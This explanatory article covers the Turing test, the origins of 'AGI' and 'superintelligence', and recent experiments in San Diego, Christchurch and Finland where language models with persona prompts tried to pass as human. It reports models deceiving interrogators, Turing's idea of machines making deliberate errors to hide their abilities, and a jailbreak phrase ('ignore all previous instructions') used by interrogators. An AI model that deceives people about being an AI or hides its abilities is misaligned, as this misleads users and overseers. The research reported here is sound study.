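# Has Artificial General Intelligence Arrived, and Does the Turing Test Still Matter?

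## The imitation game, general intelligence and superintelligence

In the Turing test, a human questioner uses text alone to try to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of mental tasks, though researchers and companies disagree about how much ability and how wide a range it requires. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks.

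For decades, these ideas mostly occupied philosophers and a small group of computer scientists. Then, in 2025 and 2026, experimenters found that people in short text chats could not reliably tell some AI models from humans. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser pointed out that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, while others require faculties that today's systems still lack. Both can be true, so it helps to know what the people who introduced these terms meant by them.

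### Turing's game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but almost at once replaced it with a guessing game. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, and he thought that absurd.

Three people play the first version of the game, a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C). The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. Questions and answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator cannot judge by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might reply that his longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.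 She can add that she is the real woman, but this does not help because the man can type the same thing.

A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman. The man's success at deceiving the interrogator therefore sets the standard for the machine. Turing did not fully specify the set-up. The machine seems at first to play against a woman, but later in the paper a man takes the part of B. On the usual reading, a computer imitates a human being of either sex, and people still disagree about what score counts as a pass. Turing sometimes called the hidden players "witnesses", and modern experimenters still use the word.

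Turing had the players type their answers to hide their voices and to draw a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty contests. The conversation can cover almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines because it could never write poetry, a chess problem, and the sum 34957 plus 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, although the correct answer is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine in the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose because perfect accuracy would give it away, so the test has always rewarded hiding abilities as well as having them.

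Turing called one objection to the game very strong: a machine might do something that should count as thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it loses. He replied that nobody need worry about this if a machine can in fact play well. Losing therefore proves little, and only success counts as evidence. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, compared this with breathing. Anyone who breathes unaided is alive, but a person can be alive without breathing unaided. Copeland argued that the game cannot define thinking for the same reason.

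The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised a different objection in a 1949 lecture, arguing that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could be sure that any other person thinks, and that in daily life people avoid the problem through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then compared the game to an oral examination that tests whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his imagined example, the examiner asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day when "a winter's day" would scan just as well. The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and also answers a follow-up question about Christmas. Turing evidently had in mind questioning of this sort, which is much more searching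 than small talk between strangers.

Turing limited the machines to digital computers, including ones that could only be imagined, since those of 1950 plainly could not play the game well. This limit excludes less than it appears to, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other if it has the right program. Turing could therefore ask whether one particular computer, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program, would play well.

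### Fifty years, or at least a hundred

Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would tell the players apart no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

This was a forecast. The sentence opens with "I believe", and Turing went on to say that conjectures do no harm as long as they are kept distinct from proved facts. He did not say that a machine passes if it fools three interrogators in ten, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many people have read him that way. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), this misreading led to the 2014 announcement that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test.

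Turing's forecast was too early. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, held a round in January 2000, almost exactly on the date he had given. The judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. Turing also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but people still dispute that machines think in 2026.

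Turing returned to the subject on BBC radio in January 1952, in a discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The script survives as *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). This time Turing described a single hidden witness and a jury whose members should not be experts on machines. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. Each jury has to judge quite a number of times, and the witness is sometimes a man, because otherwise jurors could avoid being fooled by answering "machine" every time. The Loebner result suggests that he was right to worry, because judges who are determined not to be fooled will also call some humans machines. An interrogator cannot use this strategy in the three-party version, which has one human and one machine, because calling one witness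 the machine means calling the other the human.

Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years, which meant 2052 at the earliest. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, uses this exchange to dispute the common belief that he expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier one concerned an average interrogator, five minutes and a modest error rate, while Newman was asking about an unrestricted test. But Turing never explicitly reconciled them, and he may simply have grown more cautious.

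In the same broadcast, Turing declined to define thinking. He suggested calling a machine that passes the test a "Grade A" machine, to avoid assuming that it thinks.

### Where "AGI" came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared almost half a century after Turing's paper, when computers were becoming very good at single tasks. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. That same year the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which seems to be its earliest known appearance. Writing about war, he argued that AGI, along with nanotechnology that assembles things molecule by molecule, had implications far beyond the Pentagon's idea of a "revolution in military affairs". He judged such systems by whether they could replace human brains in work such as running a factory or planning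 a battle.

The term spread independently of Gubrud's article. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for better ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

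Goertzel had two objections to the existing term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", is an unfair name for a system that plays chess like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He wanted a contrast with *narrow* AI, which does one kind of task. "AGI" also echoed the *g* factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He conceded that "general" is a matter of degree, since any real system will be better at some problems than at others.

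*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for the same book, described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Voss was concerned with how readily a machine could acquire new knowledge and skills, whereas Gubrud was concerned with which jobs it could take over. A system trained on nearly everything people have written might do many jobs while learning slowly or not at all from its own experience, and an excellent learner might be unable to do any of them on its first day. Much of the current disagreement over AGI arises because some people have Gubrud's definition in mind and others have Voss's.

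In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard suggests that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on because it turned attention from a parlour game of imitation to competence in many fields. He also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redraw the border of "real" intelligence whenever a machine crosses it. Hofstadter has a point, since chess counted for much less after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, but vanity is not the only possible explanation. Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else, which is a decent reason to think that chess had always been a poor sign of general intelligence.

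### Beyond the human level

The idea of machines more intelligent than people is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

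In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from scientific creativity to social skills and general wisdom. Under this definition, it could be one computer, a network of computers or lab-grown brain tissue. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the word to a much wider public and defined it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some later authors use a higher standard and compare the machine with large organisations of people.

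The AGI pioneers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in the same article that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

Treating generality and level of ability as separate scales is clearer. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else, so it ranks very high on ability and close to zero on generality. The first large language models could attempt a summary, a translation or a joke, but often did it badly, so they ranked high on generality and low on ability. Judged by generality alone, they already had a claim to the "G" in AGI. Someone who thinks AGI must match a competent adult will reject that claim, even if they agree about what the models did.

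### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train on text. In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because in documents such as exam papers one question often follows another.

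To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on judgements about which of two replies is better. They also train recent models extensively on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, which teaches the models to work through a problem at length before replying. At the start of a conversation, the model usually receives instructions that the user never sees, which may tell it to be a courteous assistant or to pose as a particular kind of person. The machine witness in a modern Turing test is therefore a model together with its instructions, and changing the instructions can change the result.

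An agent is a model that acts through other software in a loop. The model receives a task and writes an action, such as a web search or a command to run a program. The surrounding software, called a harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next action, and the loop continues until the task is finished. The harness may also keep notes. In most systems the model's parameters don't change during the task, so anything the agent learns lasts only as long as the notes.

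Researchers disagree about whether predicting the next word can produce general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas thinks it can, because predicting text well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world the text describes. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. One could object that language is a separate faculty in people, since patients who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, is unpersuaded for a different reason. He says a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn much better than people do from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas is talking about what the models can do, while Bach is talking about how they learned to do it, which is roughly how Gubrud and Voss differ.

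More evidence would settle some of these disagreements, but not those about the meaning of a word. Both kinds arise in each of the three questions people now ask about these systems: whether a machine has passed the Turing test and what a pass would show, whether AGI has arrived, and whether superintelligence would be a better milestone to watch for.

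## The San Diego experiments that GPT-4.5 passed

The best-known evidence that a machine has passed the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego. They started with the two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports the results of running this version as a public online game. With its best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced people that it was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5, 22% for the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, and 66% for real people.

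It is hard to say whether GPT-4 passed. Interrogators did no better than chance against it, but they still judged real people to be human more often. The scores also depend on how suspicious the interrogators are. The three-party version avoids this problem because one witness's win is the other's loss, so their win rates always add up to 100% and guessing gives each 50%.

Jones and Bergen (2026) moved to this harder version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the first results as a preprint in March 2025 and added an experiment with longer games before the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published the full paper in May 2026.

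### How the games worked

The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The undergraduates were about 21 on average and the Prolific workers about 39. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order. The researchers did not tell participants after each round whether they had guessed correctly.

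Interrogators saw two chats on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Messages could be at most 300 characters. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that its speed would not give it away. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, and the typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

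The experiments tested four machines. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were the main candidates, and each played both with and without a persona prompt, a set of instructions to pretend to be a particular kind of person. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA served as weaker opponents. ELIZA matches keywords in what the user types and fills in ready-made sentences, and is not a language model. Jones and Bergen included it to check that interrogators could catch a machine at all.

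The researchers also preregistered the study by publicly filing their hypotheses before they collected the data, so they could not choose a flattering one afterwards. Their main prediction was that interrogators would do no better than chance against the two models with personas.

This table gives the win rates, meaning the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

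| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% |
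| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% |

So when GPT-4.5 had a persona, interrogators picked it over a real person almost three times out of four.

### Why a tie is harder to prove than a win

GPT-4.5 won 111 of its 147 games on Prolific. If the interrogators had only been guessing, it would have been expected to win half of them, or 73.5. The standard deviation, which measures how far luck typically moves the total, would be √(147 × ½ × ½), or about 6.1. The actual total is 37.5 wins above the expected one, or about 6.2 standard deviations. Guessing would produce a result this high less than once in a billion experiments. (The paper gives 5.87 instead of 6.2. Measuring the same gap in log odds gives that figure, since ln(111/36) is 1.126 and its standard error is 0.192.) The calculation assumes that the games are independent, which is roughly right because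 each interrogator met GPT-4.5 only once.

That shows that GPT-4.5's win rate differs from 50%. Showing that a win rate does not differ from 50% is harder, because an experiment that is too small or carelessly run can miss a real difference. Among the undergraduates, LLaMa with a persona won 49 of 108 games, five fewer than the 54 expected if they were guessing. If they were, LLaMa would win 49 or fewer games about one time in five, so this result is not evidence that the undergraduates could spot LLaMa. But the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so the data are also compatible with undergraduates picking the real human 64% of the time.

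With few enough games, almost any machine will "pass" in this sense. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test in which a language model imitated one specific person, using ten years of that person's messages. The person's friends and colleagues picked the real person over the model in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). That isn't significantly different from chance, but the same rate over 200 rounds would have been very strong evidence that friends can tell the difference. Wellyanto and colleagues call their result only suggestive.

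Jones and Bergen dealt with the problem in two ways. Interrogators easily beat chance against ELIZA in both groups, so they were not all clicking at random. The researchers also tested whether the models with personas won significantly *more* than half their games, which is unlikely to happen by accident in a sloppy experiment. GPT-4.5 did so in both groups, but LLaMa did so only on Prolific, which makes its pass quite a bit weaker. They could also have chosen a margin in advance, say 45% to 55%, and shown that the whole confidence interval fit inside it, but this would have taken several hundred games per machine even if the true win rate were exactly 50%.

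A win rate of 73% is strange, though, because it means interrogators responded to some difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans, but in the wrong direction. Had they all reversed their verdicts, they would have been right 73% of the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never be judged human more often than real humans are, and that interrogator scores below 50% indicate a badly run experiment. They were discussing earlier two-party games, but the argument applies here too.

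Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators can't observe humanness directly, so they compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. A machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. Two humans playing against each other wouldn't necessarily split the games evenly either, since some people come across as more human than others. This seems right, and it means that a high win rate partly reflects what people in 2025 expected a chatbot to sound like.

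### The introverted nineteen-year-old

All the language models received the same basic brief. They were told that they were about to take part in a Turing test and that their goal was to convince the interrogator that they were human. The brief also included the instructions given to the human players, a description of the interface, recent news, and some things that the other players would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

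Adding this character raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, a program about sixty years old that understands nothing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the study, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make, not by displaying knowledge. He adds that they can appear human but may be worse at figuring out what appearing human requires. Even when told they were in a Turing test, they didn't adopt such a character on their own.

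One objection is that the researchers wrote the character, so they may deserve part of the credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system runs on instructions, ELIZA included, and that a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Researchers have begun to work on this. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) used the released San Diego transcripts to extract traits that separate human from machine conversation, as a basis for making models more human-like. The prompt does not seem to need a human author either, since *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a frontier model passed in Finland with a model-generated role prompt.

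The researchers tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the best combinations. This would have inflated the scores if they had reported the trial run itself, but they ran the main experiments with new games, so the selection does little harm. However, they tested only one character, so nobody can tell from these data how much its youth, shyness or slang contributed to the scores.

The human witnesses also got no comparable help, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. The prompt is therefore a good reason to doubt that GPT-4.5 seems more human than people do in general, or that it seems human by default, but not to deny that it can pass, because the model still had to improvise every reply to questions the researchers could not foresee.

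### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks about chess, sums and sonnets. In the San Diego experiments, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. In 61% they made small talk about the witness's day, job or studies, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game. Interrogators could use several approaches in one game.

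Most of the popular approaches did not work well. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because language models are trained on a great deal of writing about things like being in love or feeling the wind on your face. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, which is a message designed to make a model drop its instructions (such as "ignore all previous instructions"), but few tried either. The tricks themselves may not have helped, as skilful interrogators may just have been more likely to think of them.

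When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could "just tell". Verdicts were most accurate when they were based on how directly the witness handled questions or on what it didn't know. One interrogator picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. A machine in this game therefore has to hide what it knows, much as Turing predicted when he wrote about deliberate errors in arithmetic. But according to Hasan and colleagues, the interrogators' explanations were very often incorrect. Some people chose ELIZA over a human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

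The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every machine. They asked more logic and maths questions, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, because they were also more accurate with nearly every other approach. Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground helped, since students could ask each other about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Their advantage is somewhat surprising, since the persona was about their own age and might have been more convincing to them. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

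### Would better judges have caught it?

Rahimov and colleagues object that the interrogators received no training, no feedback and no bonus for correct answers. They also object that the San Diego researchers did not quiz participants on the rules and had them switch between the roles of interrogator and witness. A person who caught one machine might look for the same quirks in the next one and be misled. Rahimov and colleagues also find it significant that only about three quarters of interrogators identified ELIZA, which should be easy.

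Their own stricter test had fixed roles, a quiz, two simultaneous chats and a 50-cent bonus for both humans if the tester identified the machine. An off-the-shelf language model that could pass a simple test failed this one. The comparison is less informative than it sounds, because the simple test was a two-minute chat with a single partner, and the two tests also differed in pay and instructions. The San Diego games already had two of the stricter test's improvements, five minutes and a human to compare against. The point about ELIZA is still fair. If some interrogators weren't paying attention, their near-random verdicts would pull every machine's score towards 50%. That could not raise GPT-4.5's score to 73%, so inattention casts more doubt on LLaMa's result than on GPT-4.5's.

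It is less clear whether expertise would help. In the three-party games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. But in the 2024 two-party study, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting the models. Both results concern ordinary differences among volunteers. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts, paying for correct answers and letting people practise with feedback.

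Software gives a better idea of what a skilled judge could find. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), including Jones, tested how well various programs could pick out the conversation with the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of machine-written text, was right in 89%. Two language models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were right in 78% and 76%.

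Here too, giving the machines a persona made them harder to identify. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and people's from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's hardly changed. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which the two language models identified every time. Hager and colleagues caution that the newer models may have been trained on text from GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, which would make those witnesses easier to recognise.

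So the conversations did contain evidence of who was who, but people mostly missed or misread it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge can fail either because the machine's text is the same as human text or because the judge misses a difference. They tested this with more than 3,800 people, who read short stories and then two answers about each story, one by a person and one by a model. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5.

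People found it much harder to tell GPT-5's answers from human ones than GPT-4's. On a standard measure where zero means guessing, their score for spotting the human answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5, while GPT-5 scored 2.01 as the judge. Frequent chatbot users did somewhat better, but only when the task was to find the machine's answer. Participants judged written answers rather than live chats, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions. But as in San Diego, text that was only slightly more human by statistical measures was enough to make people much worse at the task.

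Whether this undermines the pass depends on who the interrogator should be. Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator, and the San Diego experiments used average people. The machine is "indistinguishable" in the sense that ordinary people can't pick it out in a live chat, although its text can be told apart from human text.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four messages from each side is a short interrogation. Splitting five minutes between two chats also gives the interrogator less time with each witness than in a two-party game of the same length. Temtsin and colleagues add that a time limit may push people towards simpler strategies, and that a chatbot can exploit it by writing long replies that leave less time for questions. The 300-character limit reduces that last problem, but not the others.

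For the PNAS paper, Jones and Bergen therefore ran a preregistered replication in which every game lasted fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who completed 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. The typical conversation now had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before and more than the 14 that Rahimov and colleagues had reported for their test.

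Interrogators mistook GPT-5 for the human in 89 of 150 games (59%) and LLaMa in 84 of 151 (56%). GPT-5's score was barely significantly above chance after a correction for multiple tests, and LLaMa's was not significantly different from chance. Against ELIZA, an easy opponent, interrogators chose wrongly in only 16 of 95 games, identifying the human 83% of the time.

Both models passed again. The extra time probably helped interrogators a little, but not enough to beat a model with a good persona. GPT-5's 59% win rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached on Prolific, though Temtsin and colleagues note that the drop could come from the model or from the longer game. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because it played both lengths with the same persona. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically significant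 on its own, and different people played the two sets of games, but both changes are in the same direction. Within the fifteen-minute games, interrogators were not more accurate when more messages were exchanged.

Typing also makes the machine harder to identify, as Turing intended. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that in a test with spoken conversations, human judges were right about 73% of the time. AI judges averaged 45%, so the advantage software has over people in judging written transcripts does not carry over to speech, at least with the models tested.

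GPT-5 is the newest model in the San Diego experiments, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model would not necessarily score higher, since GPT-4.5 without a persona did no better than the much weaker LLaMa. Longer games might be more revealing than newer models. Jones and Bergen suggest conversations of an hour or several hours, partly because these would better show whether a model could sustain the kind of long deception that fraudsters use.

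## The Christchurch and Finnish experiments, and what counts as a pass

Other researchers have got different results from those in San Diego. At the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, 37 people questioned OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked, and 36 of them identified it as the machine. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, concluded that recent claims that models had passed the test were unsupported. In 2026, two Finnish researchers tested a newer model in a language they expected it to struggle with, and it passed.

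Part of this disagreement comes from the machines and their prompts. The rest is about how often a machine must fool people to pass, which Turing never quite settled.

### Two games with no time limit

Most experimenters skip Turing's original game between a man and a woman, but Temtsin and colleagues ran it alongside the game against the computer. They recruited 210 people from the university and held 42 games of each kind. They threw out ten games because OpenAI's servers had failed or a player had misunderstood their role, which left 37 of each.

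The interrogator sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each hidden player. Interrogators first practised on a dummy chatbot that had only three replies, including "Go All Blacks!". In the real game they could take as long as they wanted. They gave their verdict by putting a sticky note on each laptop and leaving the room.

Temtsin and colleagues follow Copeland's reading of Turing, on which a machine passes if interrogators are right no more often in games against it than in games between a man and a woman. GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin. Interrogators were right in 36 of the 37 games against it (97%) but in only 16 of the 37 games between a man and a woman (43%).

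Games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and those between a man and a woman 24 minutes. The usual five-minute limit would have cut short all but 4 of the 74 games. Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of 24 to 34 minutes if experimenters need one for practical reasons.

### Why GPT-4-Turbo was so easy to spot

GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by the standards of the San Diego experiments. The researchers chose it because it cost less than GPT-4 and the GPT-4 family had done best in a short screening, in which a chatbot had to deny being a bot, say whether it was a man or a woman, and keep up the pretence for ten exchanges. But LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta released only about eight months after GPT-4-Turbo, did well in San Diego over fifteen minutes. The average Christchurch game against the computer lasted about as long, so neither the model's age nor the longer play seems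 a sufficient explanation.

Temtsin and colleagues also tested whether longer games led to more accurate verdicts, and found that duration made no significant difference once they accounted for the type of game. This is limited evidence that duration doesn't matter. Only one interrogator was wrong about the computer, so there was almost no variation in accuracy for duration to explain in those games. Interrogators also decided when to stop, and someone who recognised the machine immediately would play a short game and get it right. To measure the effect of a five-minute limit, researchers would have to impose it on a random subset of interrogators.

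That leaves the prompt, which instructed GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a University of Canterbury student with a unisex name, answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, and seldom ask questions back. It also called for frequent human-style grammatical errors, which fit oddly with formal language, especially in a chat between students. Another instruction was to wait before answering, but a language model can't delay its own replies because other software sends them. Unless that software delayed them, their speed alone may have revealed that they came from a machine.

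The San Diego character, by contrast, used slang. Without that character, GPT-4o lost 78% of its games there, which is much of the way to the 97% in Christchurch. Jones and Bergen mention other three-party tests of older models in which interrogators were right more than 90% of the time, so the Christchurch result is less of an outlier than it appears.

Temtsin and colleagues are suspicious of such characters. They suggest that GPT-4 may have done well in an earlier test by Jones and Bergen because of the prompt's "social engineering" and not the model's ability. They have a point, because a bored young person has an excuse for short, careless answers. But the man in Turing's game plays a character too, down to the length of his hair, and if the rules let a machine pretend to be human, they presumably let it pretend to be young. It seems fairest to say that GPT-4-Turbo failed with this prompt.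 The experiment is still good evidence that people with no training in AI can almost always catch a poorly disguised chatbot if they have a real person to compare it with and aren't in a hurry.

### A pass in Finnish

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen, who describe the Finnish experiment in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted in their preregistration that the machine would fail. Language models train on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. In an earlier imitation game without machines, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had trouble imitating majority Finns.

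In May 2026, 36 people completed games against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each person judged one game while acting as the human respondent in another. The judge typed a question to both the human and the machine, then saw their answers together. After each pair of answers, the judge chose which respondent they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. Judges had to complete at least three of these rounds before their final verdict.

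The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, so judges had plenty of time to think. But they asked only about five questions each on average, which gave them fewer answers to assess than judges had in the fifteen-minute San Diego games, where a typical conversation had 22 messages.

The researchers didn't want their own skill at writing prompts to affect the machine's performance, so they described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, dodges some questions and is sometimes sarcastic. This character resembles the introverted nineteen-year-old in the San Diego study. The models in that study hadn't come up with such a character by themselves, but GPT-5.2 could evidently devise one when asked for a prompt.

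Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction of their own, to make each answer about as long as the human's. This removed a useful clue. Zhao and colleagues found that length was the most informative difference between GPT-4's answers and human ones, although it mattered much less for GPT-5. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents talked in groups and then guessed who was human. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. People could pick out the agents, and they did about equally well against models that wrote very different amounts, so length is probably not the only giveaway. The Finnish data can't show how much the length instruction helped.

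Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. A verdict counted as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. The researchers summarised the verdicts with an *identification ratio*:

(right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and about 0 if they are all guessing. The Christchurch interrogators would score (36 − 1) / 37, or 0.95, against GPT-4-Turbo. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if the ratio did not differ significantly from zero, and the model met that criterion.

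### What 36 games can show

With so few games, the ratio is very uncertain. Its standard deviation across judges was 0.97, so the standard error is 0.97/√36, or about 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. If no judge is undecided, a ratio of 0.36 means judges pick the human 68% of the time. The experiment therefore rules out anything like the Christchurch result, but Finns could still be moderately good at spotting the machine. If their true success rate were 65%, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

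On individual questions, judges were right about 66 pairs of answers, wrong about 70 and undecided about 42. When the researchers averaged these verdicts for each judge, the mean ratio was −0.03, with a confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.15. Judges were therefore probably not much good at telling the two apart from a single answer, though a whole conversation could reveal more. Including a weak opponent like ELIZA would have helped show how well the Finnish judges could do against an easier machine.

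In the experiment's favour, the researchers had bet against the result they got, so they weren't hoping for a tie.

### Why colloquial Finnish misled the judges

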